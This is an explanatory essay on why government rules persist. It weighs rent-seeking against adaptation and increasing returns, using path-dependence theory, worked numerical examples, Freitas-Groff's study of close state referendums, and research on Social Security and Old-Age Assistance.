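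Adaptive expectations are forecasts that help bring about what they predict. Suppose a government announces that it will ban a refrigerant gas in five years. Manufacturers who believe the announcement redesign their refrigerators, so by the fifth year they no longer need the gas and have no reason to fight the ban. Those who expect the government to back down keep their old designs, which gives them a strong reason to lobby against the ban when the deadline arrives.

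The refrigerator makers' beliefs about how long a rule will last change what they build, whereas the beliefs of New York's taxi owners changed only the price of an existing permit. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of his model, Arthur (1989) found that rational expectations about what later users will choose can make lock-in worse.

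### From technologies to institutions

The economist Douglass North argued in 1990 that all four features apply to institutions as well as technologies, and Pierson builds on his argument. A new institution often costs a lot to set up. People then learn to work within it, benefit from others doing the same, and plan on it lasting.

North thought institutions produced the largest returns in combination. People create organisations suited to existing institutions, and those organisations encourage further institutions that suit them. He observed that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. He used this to explain why poor countries do not simply copy the practices of rich ones and catch up, as standard economic theory predicts they would.

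North's argument implies that much of the disruption from repealing a single regulation may fall on arrangements outside the regulation itself. If a country requires official approval before anyone can sell a medicine, insurers may come to pay only for approved medicines, courts may treat approval as evidence that the manufacturer took care, and universities may train people to run the necessary trials. These arrangements would all work badly if approval disappeared, although none of them appears in the law on medicines. A reformer who counted only the drug companies' compliance costs would therefore underestimate the disruption from repeal.

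### Why politics may be especially prone to lock-in

Pierson argues that increasing returns are common in politics for four reasons. The first is that politics depends on collective action. Most people will put effort into a party or a campaign only if they expect enough others to do the same, since a bill that nearly passes gains them nothing. A group that attracts enough people therefore tends to last.

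He cites a study by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had once enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. The study leaves out associations that never grew large, so it can't show how many failed early. But it suggests that an association with a mass membership can survive enormous changes in society. If a policy brings its supporters together, they may still be organised after the policy's original purpose has gone.

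Political arrangements are also hard to leave. An employee with an unpleasant boss can look for another job, but a citizen who dislikes a law usually has to obey it or emigrate. Opponents of a law therefore adapt to it along with its supporters. A firm that lobbied against a safety rule will still train its staff to comply, and repeal would then make that training less valuable, just as it would for a firm that wanted the rule.

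Pierson treats authority as a source of path dependence separate from the four that Arthur described. People who win control of a government can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage may grow into a large one. He draws on the political scientist John Gaventa, whose work suggests that open conflict may fade as the gap in power widens, because the weaker side expects to lose and stops trying. An observer could easily mistake this quiet for consent, or for the neglect described earlier. It could explain why the American car industry seldom had to speak up for the truck duty, but showing that it does would take evidence about would-be opponents.

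Politics is also hard to understand. A firm can learn from its profits whether a decision has worked, but a government has no equally clear measure, and a policy's results may take years to appear. Voters and officials therefore rely on their existing beliefs about the world. Pierson cites research in psychology and organisation theory suggesting that they absorb evidence that fits those beliefs and filter out evidence that doesn't. A belief about what a policy achieves can thus survive for the same reasons as the policy itself, especially if many people share it.

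These features make increasing returns common, and Pierson gives three reasons why they are also harder to reverse in politics than in business. The first is that competition and learning correct fewer mistakes. An inefficient firm may lose its customers to a better one, but no rival agency will take over an inefficient regulator's licence-holders. Officials do learn from failure, but they still face switching costs even when they know what to change.

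Politicians also tend to focus on the near future. In 1981 an adviser urged David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension system. Stockman declined to spend political capital on a problem expected in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem." Suppose a reform would cost the public 10 in each of its first two years and then save 5 a year for twenty years. The public would gain 80 overall, but a politician facing an election after two years could show voters only the costs.

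Lastly, political institutions favour the status quo. Veto points don't become harder to clear over time, but they can decide the outcome when something else reduces support for repeal. If 65 of 100 legislators favour repeal in the early years and only 55 do after people have adapted, repeal can still pass by simple majority but not in a chamber that requires 60 votes.

Pierson gives reasons, based on the nature of politics, to expect lock-in, but he does not measure how often it happens. Some scholars doubt that increasing returns explain this much. Scott Page has argued that they are not enough on their own to produce path dependence, and Herman Schwartz thinks political scientists borrowed the idea too freely. Policies also do not always become more entrenched with age, since some gradually turn people against them.

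### Replacing a rule and abolishing it

Most of this theory concerns how hard it is to switch from one arrangement to another, but a government can also repeal a rule without replacing it. Learning protects a rule to a different degree in each case.

Suppose a rule costs a firm 10 in its first year (year 0), and the cost falls by 1 a year to 5 as staff learn how to comply. The government is considering a replacement that would cost the firm 7 every year.

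| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the old rule | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Cost of the replacement | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Firm's gain from replacement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Firm's gain from abolition | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

If the firm looks only at the current year's bill, it prefers the replacement until year 3, when the two rules cost the same, and the old rule after that. It then defends the old rule because complying with it is cheaper each year, not because of the 34 it has spent on compliance by the start of year 4. A second firm that had also spent 34 but had just lost all its experienced staff would prefer the replacement, because its yearly cost would be back at 10.

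The two firms have spent the same amount and differ only in their future costs of staying. Pierson avoids the term "sunk costs" to keep past spending distinct from future costs.

A firm that looks further ahead will defend the old rule sooner. The old rule costs it 6 more than the replacement over the first three years, but saves it money from year 4, and the firm is ahead by the end of year 7. If it expects the rule to last at least eight years, and values future money as highly as present money, it should oppose the replacement from the first day. If it expects the government to drop the old rule within a few years, it has no reason to accept the higher early costs.

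Learning also halves the firm's yearly saving from abolition, from 10 to 5, so the firm may campaign for abolition less keenly. But the saving never becomes a loss, so learning should protect a rule better against replacement than against abolition. This is an inference from the arithmetic that neither Arthur nor Pierson makes, and it changes if the rule gives the firm something in return.

Market access is a likely example. Suppose that compliance earns a firm a certificate that allows it to sell abroad, and that those sales bring in 6 a year. In year 0, abolition would save the firm 10 in compliance costs and lose it 6 in sales, so the firm would support abolition. From year 5 onwards, abolition would save it only 5 and still lose it 6, so the firm would resist. The firm changes sides because it has learned to comply more cheaply, while the certificate's value has stayed the same.

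Learning can also give some people a more direct stake in keeping a policy. An accountant who has spent ten years mastering a complicated tax code can sell that knowledge only while the code stays complicated, so he would lose more from abolition now than at the start of his career. Coordination effects can also protect a rule against abolition, since hardly any driver wants to do without a rule of the road. This protection is weaker if people would keep following the convention without a law.

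### Can lock-in be a mistake?

Before Arthur, economists generally expected markets to choose the best technology. According to Page, Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* made that expectation conditional. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that past choices constrain present ones, but they doubt that markets often get stuck with an option that people could have improved on. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence to make this point.

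In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but these are not a problem. For example, a factory owner is right to keep an old machine for as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly with the information they have, then regret the choice when they learn that another would have been better. In third-degree path dependence, people fail to take a better option even though it is known and within reach, either at the time of the original choice or later. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only this last kind as a market failure.

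*Path Dependence*, a legal encyclopedia entry by Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), reprints a table from Arthur's 1989 article and uses it to test whether lock-in to a worse technology is plausible. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Above 30 users, B is worth more than A would be with the same number, and at 100 users B is worth 34 and A 20. The first user chooses A because it is worth more at that point, the next user has even more reason to do so, and B never gets started.

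Liebowitz and Margolis answer that this leaves out anyone who could make money by getting B started. A company with a patent on B could pay the first users to adopt it. If the values rise evenly, the first user would need 6, each later user would need slightly less, and the company would have spent about 63 in total by the time B was worth as much as A. Even if the value to each user stayed fixed at what it was when he joined, 100 users of B would together be better off by 390 than 100 users of A, so the company could recover its money by charging later users more. Users who can forecast that B will become popular may need no payment, just as people bought compact-disc players in the 1980s without waiting for everyone else.

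Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard examples. The economist Paul David had argued that typists remained stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although August Dvorak's later design was much better. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the claims for the Dvorak keyboard to Dvorak's own writings and found that he had supervised the navy study that seemed to prove its superiority. Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start in home video and still lost to VHS, whose tapes ran longer. Arthur had listed Britain's narrow-gauge railways among his cases of lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis respond to a related complaint, that British railways used backward little coal cars, by citing Van Vleck's finding that the cars suited British conditions. Refuting a few examples doesn't prove that harmful lock-in is rare, but people who believed in it had repeatedly relied on these ones.

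Their distinction matters for policy because a locked-in rule need not be a mistake. The factory owner would not buy his old machine today, but he is right to keep it. Likewise, a country that would choose a different rule if it were starting from scratch may do best to keep its current one because of the cost of retraining everyone who works with it. A government can use the counterfactual test to identify a rule that nobody would adopt afresh, but not to decide whether repealing it is worth the trouble.

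Pierson replies that even an unavoidable mistake helps explain how a society got where it is. He also thinks that the argument from foresight covers only part of the economy. A firm that helps make a town the centre of its industry benefits its neighbours without being paid for it, so it has too little reason to pick the best town.

His main reply is that ownership and foresight work much less well in politics. Nobody can patent a better tax system, raise venture capital for it or use later profits to pay the first taxpayers to join. Markets depend on property law and other institutions, so they can't be relied on to create those institutions.

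Liebowitz and Margolis concede much of this. Where people can't make voluntary deals, they write, poor arrangements may last a long time. A despot's subjects might all gain from a better system, but they have no enforceable contract to buy him out. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters face a similar obstacle when a reform's winners promise to compensate its losers. Liebowitz and Margolis are also "less sanguine" about law that develops out of earlier law, though they criticise North for accepting examples of lock-in that they consider false.

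Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied how American states adopted laws on limited liability companies, a form of business that protects its owners from the company's debts. The states' laws became very similar, as coordination effects would predict, but the first version was not especially likely to become the standard. Early adoption did not give a rule the lasting advantage that a simple theory of lock-in implies.

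However, the states were better placed than most governments to avoid lock-in. They could see how one another's laws worked, and a business that disliked its own state's law could often organise under another's. These pressures resemble the competition and learning that Pierson finds weak in politics. A national government that imposes one rule on everybody cannot observe alternatives within its borders, so it may be much slower to find out that another rule would have worked better.

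## How could an observer tell the two explanations apart?

The people who defend a rule may both earn a rent from it and have adapted their work to it, and the rent may depend on the adaptation. Coate and Morris's model, for example, fits both explanations, because the firm that lobbies for the policy has also adapted to it.

### Lobbying that depends on adaptation

In the earlier invented example for that model, the favoured sector pays the firm 4 more per period than the ordinary one, moving costs the firm 2, and the politician will keep the policy for a payment of 2 once the firm has moved.

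Suppose a government adopts the policy for a good but temporary reason. The firm plans for two periods. It expects to spend 2 on moving, gain 4 in each period and pay the politician 2 in the second, which would leave it 4 better off. It moves, and when the original reason disappears it pays to keep the policy. If the government had done nothing, a firm that moved early would have spent a period in the favoured sector without the policy's benefits. If the loss from doing so is large enough, the firm stays put, and in the second period it would pay only 2 for a policy that the politician would sell for 4.

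This happens more often as the cost of moving rises. In the table, γ is again the politician's willingness to sacrifice the country's wealth for personal gain.

| Cost of moving | The politician keeps the policy, once the firm has moved, if γ is above | The politician would introduce it afresh if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 9.0 |

A politician whose γ lies between the two figures will keep the policy but would never introduce it. Coate and Morris therefore predict that policies persist more where firms have made larger investments they can't recover, and a historical institutionalist would expect the same.

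The result has limits. A politician who cares only about the country's wealth always drops the policy, and one who cares only about himself always keeps it in return for payment, so the policy's history affects neither decision. Voters might also respond to the policy by electing someone less easily swayed by payments. If there are several firms, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the policy may then end even though they would have been willing to pay for it together.

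Coate and Morris also conclude that a government may refuse a policy that would help everybody for a few years, because it expects its successor to keep the policy after it has become harmful. They add that the same mechanism can make reforms last. If the World Bank lends to a country on condition that it suspends a subsidy for one period, the subsidised firm may move back to the ordinary sector. Once there, it no longer finds the subsidy worth buying, so the subsidy does not return when the condition ends.

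Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, found more common ground than scholars usually assume between historical institutionalists and those who, like public-choice writers, start from individuals' rational choices, though the two groups still approach empirical problems differently. An observer can therefore ask where the defenders' loss from repeal would come from, but can't sort rules cleanly into two kinds. Coate and Morris's settled firm would pay up to 6 to keep the policy, 4 for the favour and 2 to avoid the cost of moving back.

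### Does path dependence add anything?

If increasing returns are rare in politics, adaptation can't explain many old rules, and an observer will less often need to tell the two explanations apart. Pierson thinks increasing returns are probably common there. Herman Schwartz, in the working paper *Path Dependence*, doubts that the idea carries over from economics to politics.

Arthur's idea of increasing returns seems to apply to some rules and not to others, so an observer has to check each case. In Arthur's market, a technology improves for every later user as more people adopt it. Some rules work the same way. Drivers gain from a rule of the road because others follow it, and no lobby has to defend it. A tariff, however, may become more valuable each year to the firms behind it while costing everybody else as much as before. If it then gets harder to repeal, the growing power of its beneficiaries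 could explain that without increasing returns in Arthur's sense.

Scott Page (2006), in an article also called *Path Dependence*, raises a different objection, that scholars use one phrase for several kinds of historical influence. The past can affect what happens next year without affecting where things settle in the long run. Suppose a country with a certain rule has a 2 per cent chance of repealing it each year, and a country without the rule has a 1 per cent chance of adopting it. After fifty years, 48 per cent of the countries that began with the rule have it, against 26 per cent of those that began without it. Eventually the share settles at a third in both groups. The ergodic theorem, which Page cites, guarantees this convergence whenever the number of possible situations is finite, the chances of moving between them stay fixed, and every situation can be reached from every other.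 Anyone who claims permanent lock-in has to say which of these conditions fails. The narrow sense of path dependence implies that the chances don't stay fixed, because repeal becomes less likely as people adapt.

Page also asks whether the order of events matters. In the Polya urn, the standard illustration of path dependence, it doesn't, because three red draws and one black draw leave the same urn in any order. Page calls such processes "phat-dependent" ("phat" is an anagram of "path") and reserves "path-dependent" for those in which order can matter.

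Page mainly argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter in the long run. They are not sufficient because one option may have much stronger increasing returns than its rivals. Steam, electric and petrol cars all became cheaper and easier to use as more people bought them, but petrol was easier to carry to farms in a mostly rural America. Page thinks petrol would probably have won almost every time if history were rerun.

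To show that they are not necessary, he describes an urn with four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown work the same way. Drawing a colour makes that colour less likely next time but makes the pair it belongs to more likely, and early draws decide the long-run balance between the pairs. A licensing law might similarly lead to training colleges, whose graduates then support licensing.

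Page argues that history matters mainly because one choice harms its alternatives. In his example, five people can buy two kinds of typewriter at $5 each. If each sale makes that kind more valuable to everybody and doesn't change the value of the other, all five end up owning both kinds, whatever the order of sales. If each sale instead lowers the value of the other kind, the first few sales can shut one kind out.

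He reads the history of American health insurance the same way, using an account by the political scientist Jacob Hacker. Wage controls in the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but not from offering health benefits. Medical care then developed around employers' plans, which made those plans more attractive and individual plans less so.

One reply to Page is that Pierson already defines increasing returns relative to the alternatives, so his definition includes any damage a rule does to its rivals. A country can also usually have only one rule of a given kind. Page himself accepts that benefits to later users strengthen the effect of damage to rivals, and that the most extreme cases probably involve both. His examples still show that more evidence is needed. If firms' compliance costs fall each year, an observer has evidence of learning. To show that learning makes the rule harder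 to repeal, the observer must also find that the alternatives have become harder to adopt, perhaps because no laboratory has trained anyone to run a different test.

Jackson and Kollman (2010), in *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example*, turned Page's definition into a statistical condition. In many models, this year's value is a fraction of last year's value plus the effect of present conditions. If the fraction is always a half, a shock of 8 shrinks to 4 after one year, 2 after two, and less than 0.01 after ten. Jackson and Kollman show that in common models of this sort, the process can be path dependent only if the fraction changes over time and reaches 1 at some point. Otherwise, present conditions alone determine where the process settles.

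This test needs a measure that varies from year to year, such as an industry's prices or public support for a rule. Whether the rule is in force isn't a suitable measure, because for a rule that has lasted forty years the answer is the same every year. Passing the test also wouldn't separate the two explanations, because past events can affect the present through both a licence price and an industry's habits.

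### What to look for while the rule stands

The two theories do suggest different things to look for before anybody repeals the rule. The predictions in the table are inferences from them.

| | If rents protect the rule | If adaptation protects the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who defends it? | Firms, licence-holders and officials who earn more because of it | Anyone who has organised their work around it, including people who pay more because of it |
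| What would they lose? | Extra income, or the price they paid for it | Skills, equipment and arrangements that work best under the rule |
| Could cash make up the loss? | Yes, at about the value of the rent | Yes for retraining; less easily where the loss depends on what others do |
| When does resistance appear? | At once, because buyers price in the rent when they hear of the rule | Over years, as people adapt |
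| Do former opponents change sides? | If they find that the rule keeps rivals out | As complying gets cheaper and they build on the rule |

A list of a rule's defenders shows who can organise, but it may omit people who would lose from repeal. Those who have adapted to the rule may be as scattered as Olson's ten million households and leave no trace in lobbying records. The most useful defenders to find are those who lose money because of the rule. If hospitals pay higher prices because a country requires approval of medicines, and still want to keep the requirement, they are not protecting a rent. But they may support it because they think it is a good rule, rather than because they have adapted to it. Comparing their opinions with those of hospitals in a similar country without the requirement would help to settle that.

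It is easier to divide the losses from repeal into rent and adaptation when a permit is sold with something a firm could build itself. Suppose a new plant costs $50 million and an identical one with a permit sells for $80 million. The extra $30 million is probably capitalised rent, while the equipment that would be useless without the rule is an adaptation. A good location or a temporary boom could also explain some of the premium, so the comparison works best across several sales.

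Whether a policy survives when its defenders could be paid cash instead is not a fully reliable test. Coate and Morris consider a politician who can also give the firm money directly, with some waste. If he cares only about the country's total wealth, not who bears the cost, the firm may get both the money and the policy. If voters will bear only a limited burden, he has to choose. Suppose the policy costs the public 10 and is worth 6 to the firm. If delivering one unit of cash costs the public 1.2, the same burden gives the firm about 8.3, and he should replace the policy with cash. If it costs 2, the firm gets only 5, and he should keep the policy. A policy may therefore survive because cash is wasteful to deliver, even if money could fully compensate its defenders.

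A refused offer of compensation is weak evidence, since a rule's defenders may doubt that a later government will go on paying. An observer could instead ask how much compensation each defender would accept to give up the rule alone, and how much if everybody gave it up. A taxi owner loses roughly the same rent whether the city cancels his medallion or all of them. A railway that changes gauge by itself loses its through traffic, and would need much less compensation if its neighbours changed too. When the second sum is much lower than the first, coordination is protecting the rule. The comparison wouldn't detect learning effects, because a firm has to retrain its own staff whatever the others do.

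The timing of resistance is an imperfect way to tell the two explanations apart, because either can produce early or late resistance. Investors may price in a rent before the rule exists. If they give a bill a 60 per cent chance of passing and it would be worth $100 million to a firm, the firm's shares should gain about $60 million in value before the vote and only $40 million more on the day it passes. Adaptation can also start early, as when manufacturers redesign their refrigerators before a ban takes effect.

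Rents can also produce resistance that grows over the years. Coate and Morris mention an argument that a policy's beneficiaries can organise more easily once they see who else benefits. Licence-holders might therefore lobby harder in year five than in year one, even if they haven't changed how they work. The transitional gains trap may add to this if people who bought their licences fight harder than those who got them free.

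The hardest case to classify is a firm that opposed a rule and later defends it. The firm may have learned to comply cheaply, or noticed that small rivals can't. It may also have found that its own learning keeps rivals out. In the earlier example, where a firm's yearly compliance cost falls from 10 to 5, a newcomer spends 15 more over its first five years than an experienced firm, so experienced firms can charge slightly more without attracting competitors. Here adaptation creates the rent, so an observer can't clearly tell which of the two protects the rule.

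Otherwise, the observer can watch how the firm reacts to proposed amendments. One amendment might keep a limit on permits but replace the safety test that permit-holders must pass. Another might keep the test but give a permit to everyone who passes. A firm protecting a rent should accept the new test and oppose lifting the limit, while a firm protecting its staff's experience should do the opposite. A firm that opposes both amendments may be protecting both the rent and the experience, or may fear that any change to the law will lead to more.

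### Data on prices, profits, entry and lobbying

An observer needs to know the industry's costs as well as its prices, because a rule that raises costs raises prices even if nobody earns a rent. Suppose a rule adds 8 to the cost of making each unit of a product and the price rises by 8. Seven years later, experienced firms can comply for 4 a unit. If other firms can enter and learn, competition should push the price increase down towards 4. If the price stays 8 higher, profits rise by 4 a unit and hardly anyone enters, something is probably keeping competitors out. Prices and profits in a similar industry without the rule would show whether rising demand was responsible instead. Accounting profits can mislead if licences have been sold, because a later owner may earn only a normal return on what he paid.

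Fewer new firms could mean that permits are scarce or that newcomers find the rule hard to learn. Looking at which firms do enter helps to distinguish the two. Companies that have worked under a similar rule abroad already have most of the skills needed to comply. If they enter easily while inexperienced firms stay away, learning is the main obstacle. If they can't get in either, the obstacle is more likely the permit. The observer would have to allow for ordinary reasons foreign firms stay out, such as transport costs.

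Lobbying records are useful mainly for showing when a firm changed sides on a rule. American disclosure reports list the issues a firm lobbied on and its total spending, but the firm doesn't have to report which side it took. Letters to regulators about proposed changes do state a position, and often a reason. An observer could collect a firm's letters over ten or twenty years and compare the timing of any change of side with changes in its compliance costs and its market. If the firm came to support the rule as its costs fell, with the same competitors as before, it had probably adapted. If it did so after smaller rivals closed, while its own costs stayed high, it probably valued the rule as a barrier to entry. The stated reasons deserve less weight than the dates, because few firms will tell a regulator that they want less competition.

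Even good data may not be enough when a rule covers only a handful of companies. The largest have usually spent the most on compliance and also gain the most from the absence of small rivals, so either explanation could account for their support. Firms that faced little threat from new competitors before the rule are more informative. A gas pipeline company seldom has a competitor on the same route, so a safety rule gives it little extra protection from competition. If it opposed the rule at first and now defends it, adaptation is the more likely reason.

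## Do policies build their own support over time?

Public choice and historical institutionalism both imply that adopting a rule changes the politics around it. The rule may gain more determined defenders, or people may get used to it. If this happens often, a place that adopted a policy long ago should be far more likely to have it today than a similar place that rejected it, and support for the policy should have grown since. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested both predictions on more than 800 American state policies. He found that adoption can matter for a century, but no evidence that policies create their own support.

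### Eight hundred close votes

A state that adopted a policy in 1920 and still has it may simply have voters who have always liked it. To get round this problem, Freitas-Groff studied state referendums since 1900 that could easily have gone the other way, because the vote came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. He then traced whether each policy was in force in later years. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* carries the abstract of his 2023 Stanford paper.

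Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A measure that gets 50.3 per cent of the vote becomes law and one that gets 49.7 per cent does not, though they have almost the same support and rain on polling day may decide which of them passes. The researcher plots later outcomes against vote share, fits a line on each side of the threshold, and takes the jump between the lines at the threshold as the effect of passing. The method works as long as campaigners can't steer a vote to land just above the threshold.

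Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Many of the policies that failed had passed later, usually within the first few decades.

This comes close to the counterfactual test, with proposals that narrowly failed standing in for a country that never had the rule. Of every 100 policies that voters narrowly approved a century ago, nearly 80 are still in force. Judging by the narrow failures, nearly 40 would exist today even if the vote had failed. The other 40 or so are in force because the vote passed. The century estimate rests on a small part of the data, because only votes held before the mid-1920s are old enough to count.

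### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to the rise and fall of political interest (Stanford IRiSS, *Zach Freitas-Groff*). People tend to start a campaign when interest in a subject is unusually high, so a few years later interest has usually fallen back toward its normal level.

Suppose it costs $2 million to get a measure on the ballot and campaign for it. When the subject is in the news, supporters and opponents would each pay $3 million to get their way. In an ordinary year, neither side would pay more than $500,000. The supporters launch their campaign while the subject is in the news. If the measure passes, the opponents have no reason to seek repeal until the subject is back in the news, and if it fails, the supporters have no reason to try again until then. The result therefore stands for a long time, even though nobody has profited from the policy or reorganised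 their life around it.

The lasting effect of a vote does not seem to be explained by people forgetting policies that don't matter. Freitas-Groff graded each policy's impact on a five-point scale and also used official forecasts of its effect on public finances. Neither measure predicted how long the effect of the vote would last. The effect grew when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, because legislatures often repeal such laws.

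Attention modestly predicted how long the effect of the vote lasted. The effect faded faster for policies that directly affected more people and for those that newspapers had covered heavily before the election season. The difficulty of getting a measure on the ballot varies by state, but it made little difference to persistence, which is some evidence against the view that veto points explain most old policies.

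The effect of a vote also declines more slowly as time passes. The gap between passed and failed policies is 100 points on the day of the vote and about 50 points half a century later. If it kept halving every 50 years, it would be 25 points after a century, but it is about 40. Increasing returns could produce this pattern by making policies harder to repeal with age. It can also appear when no policy becomes harder to repeal, if some policies are more contested than others. In the invented example below, people keep fighting over 40 of every 100 policies, and for those the effect of the original vote halves every 10 years. They mostly ignore the other 60, for which it halves every 170 years.

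| Years after the vote | Points from the 40 contested policies | Points from the 60 ignored policies | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| 50 | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Contested policies settle within a few decades at whatever current politics favours, and the original vote then matters only for policies that few people think about. So the average policy changes less and less, even though each one is as easy to change as ever. A falling rate of repeal is therefore poor evidence that a rule has made itself harder to repeal.

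This account partly matches public-choice theory. Olson would expect most people to lose interest in a rule, but his theory also requires a small group that stays alert and keeps the rule in place. If such groups were the main reason policies last, one might expect the policies with the richest defenders to last longest, but Freitas-Groff's results are similar across subjects and for policies of the left and the right. His categories are crude for this purpose, since a single subject, such as farming, can include both a price cartel for a few growers and a food-safety law for everybody. Rejected measures are also hard to explain with Olson's theory, because rejection lasts for decades too, even though a policy that never took effect has no licence-holders or officials to defend it. The people who defeated it may have stayed organised, but fading attention explains why both adopted and rejected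 policies stay that way without that assumption.

The results are a more direct problem for historical institutionalists. If people come to rely on policies as they adapt to them, opinion should move towards a policy after it passes. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy. He found weak evidence that passing one measure affects later votes on the same policy, prompting further steps in some cases and a backlash in others. He did not study effects on other policies in the same field.

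Where advocates stay organised, a defeat may not last long. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applies the same design to local votes on preserving land. Municipalities where a measure barely fails go on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than those where one barely passes. Freitas-Groff's figure of 40 points already reflects such repeat attempts. Correcting for them raises the estimate to about 60 points for a successful campaign that nobody would otherwise have run. The correction assumes that passing a measure has the same effect on a later attempt as on the first.

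The study has other limits. Close votes are weak evidence about policies that most people want, so Freitas-Groff added a simulation in a later version of the paper. Among proposals with more than 55 per cent support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because popular proposals tend to pass sooner or later. His smaller samples of foreign referendums and acts of Congress showed a similar pattern. But bills that fail in Congress often return in a weaker form, as do tax measures that voters reject, so the difference between having a policy and not having it may be smaller than it looks. He also has few observations of any one kind of policy, so his results can't rule out that a minority of policies do build strong support. The results also don't show whether a law still on the books does what it once did, since the study counts a policy that has drifted as in force.

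### Pensioners who defend their pensions

Social Security is the best-documented candidate for a policy that created its own defenders. It began in 1935 with small payments to a minority of retired people. By the 1970s it covered nearly all older Americans, and its payments rose with prices. According to Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, older people went from the least politically active age group to the most active over the same period.

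Campbell, a political scientist, argues that Social Security made it possible for older Americans to become active in politics by giving them a steady income and time to spare. It also gave them a reason to follow politics, because their living standards now visibly depended on government decisions. Since eligibility for a pension depended on age, older people became a group that parties and lobbies could appeal to. AARP, the largest of those lobbies, grew after 1958 partly by offering its members insurance, which fits Olson's account of how large groups form.

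Older Americans' health and education, among other things, also changed in those decades, so the rise in activity proves little by itself. Comparing richer and poorer pensioners gives stronger evidence. In most countries and on most issues, people with more money participate more in politics. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, looked for an exception where the poor had more at stake. In 1992 the poorest two fifths of older Americans got more than 80 per cent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18 per cent.

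She used a 1990 survey that asked recipients whether they had ever complained to an elected official about their payments, and whether the programme had influenced their vote or a campaign donation. Richer pensioners were less likely to report each of the three, although they were more active on other issues, as richer people are in the rest of the population. The reversal was strongest for letters to officials. If free time or the habits of an older generation explained everything, one would not expect poorer pensioners to be especially active on the one programme they depend on.

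The letters are better evidence than the votes and donations. People write to officials about a particular issue, but they vote for many reasons and may mention Social Security only because an interviewer asked about it. The comparison also can't show how active these people would have been if the programme had not existed.

Attention to Social Security also lasted. In a 1981 survey, 81 per cent of people aged 65 and over said they followed news of it closely, compared with 54 per cent of younger adults. No age group took as much interest in any other subject. That year the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees and delay a cost-of-living increase. Pensioners sent Congress a surge of letters, and the proposals soon disappeared.

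The defenders lost some ground in 1983, when Congress delayed the cost-of-living increase by six months and began to tax the benefits of better-off recipients. Congress also raised the age for a full pension, but only for people born in 1938 or later, who were then 45 or younger and did not yet think of themselves as pensioners. Some of the savings therefore came from people who were not yet attached to the programme, as one would expect if attachment comes from receiving benefits.

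### A pension for the poor

Social Security covered everybody at about the same time, so researchers have no comparable group without it. Old-Age Assistance, created by the same 1935 act, varied from state to state. It paid cash to destitute old people after a caseworker examined their circumstances, and the federal government matched what each state chose to spend. By December 1940 the average payment was $20.24 a month, and during these years the programme reached about a quarter of Americans aged 65 and over.

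Ternullo's *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy* used these differences to study presidential elections from 1932 to 1940. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose turnout in states with generous payments rose by 5 points in counties with many old people and by 3 points in other counties, while in less generous states it rose by 4 and 3. The extra rise in the older counties was 2 points in the generous states and 1 point in the others, so the method attributes the 1-point difference to the more generous payments. It relies on the assumption that the older counties would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups of states.

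Ternullo found that an average increase in the payment per recipient raised turnout by 0.93 points in counties with many old people. Extending the programme to a larger share of the elderly had no effect on turnout. The size of the payment seems to have mattered more than the number of recipients, and caseworkers' humiliating questions did not keep recipients from voting. However, these are county figures and can't establish which individuals voted.

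The higher turnout didn't always help the programme's creators. In older counties that leaned Republican, the expansion cost Franklin Roosevelt votes, apparently because it brought more elderly Republicans to the polls. Ternullo draws on earlier research suggesting that beneficiaries seldom switch parties out of gratitude, since a voter would have to like the programme, work out which party was responsible and care about it more than about other issues. A programme may therefore mobilise people who vote for its opponents, which protects it only if those opponents come to value it too. Old-Age Assistance remained the main public support for old people until payments under Social Security's pension insurance overtook it in the 1950s.

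Pension insurance was protected in a way that did not depend on how anyone voted. Campbell (2012), in *Policy makes Politics*, describes Pierson's account of the "double payment" problem, which has obstructed plans to replace public pensions with private accounts. Today's payroll taxes pay today's pensions. If Congress let a worker put his $5,000 of yearly payroll tax into his own account, someone would still have to find $5,000 for the people whose pensions that tax now pays. One generation would therefore have to pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own.

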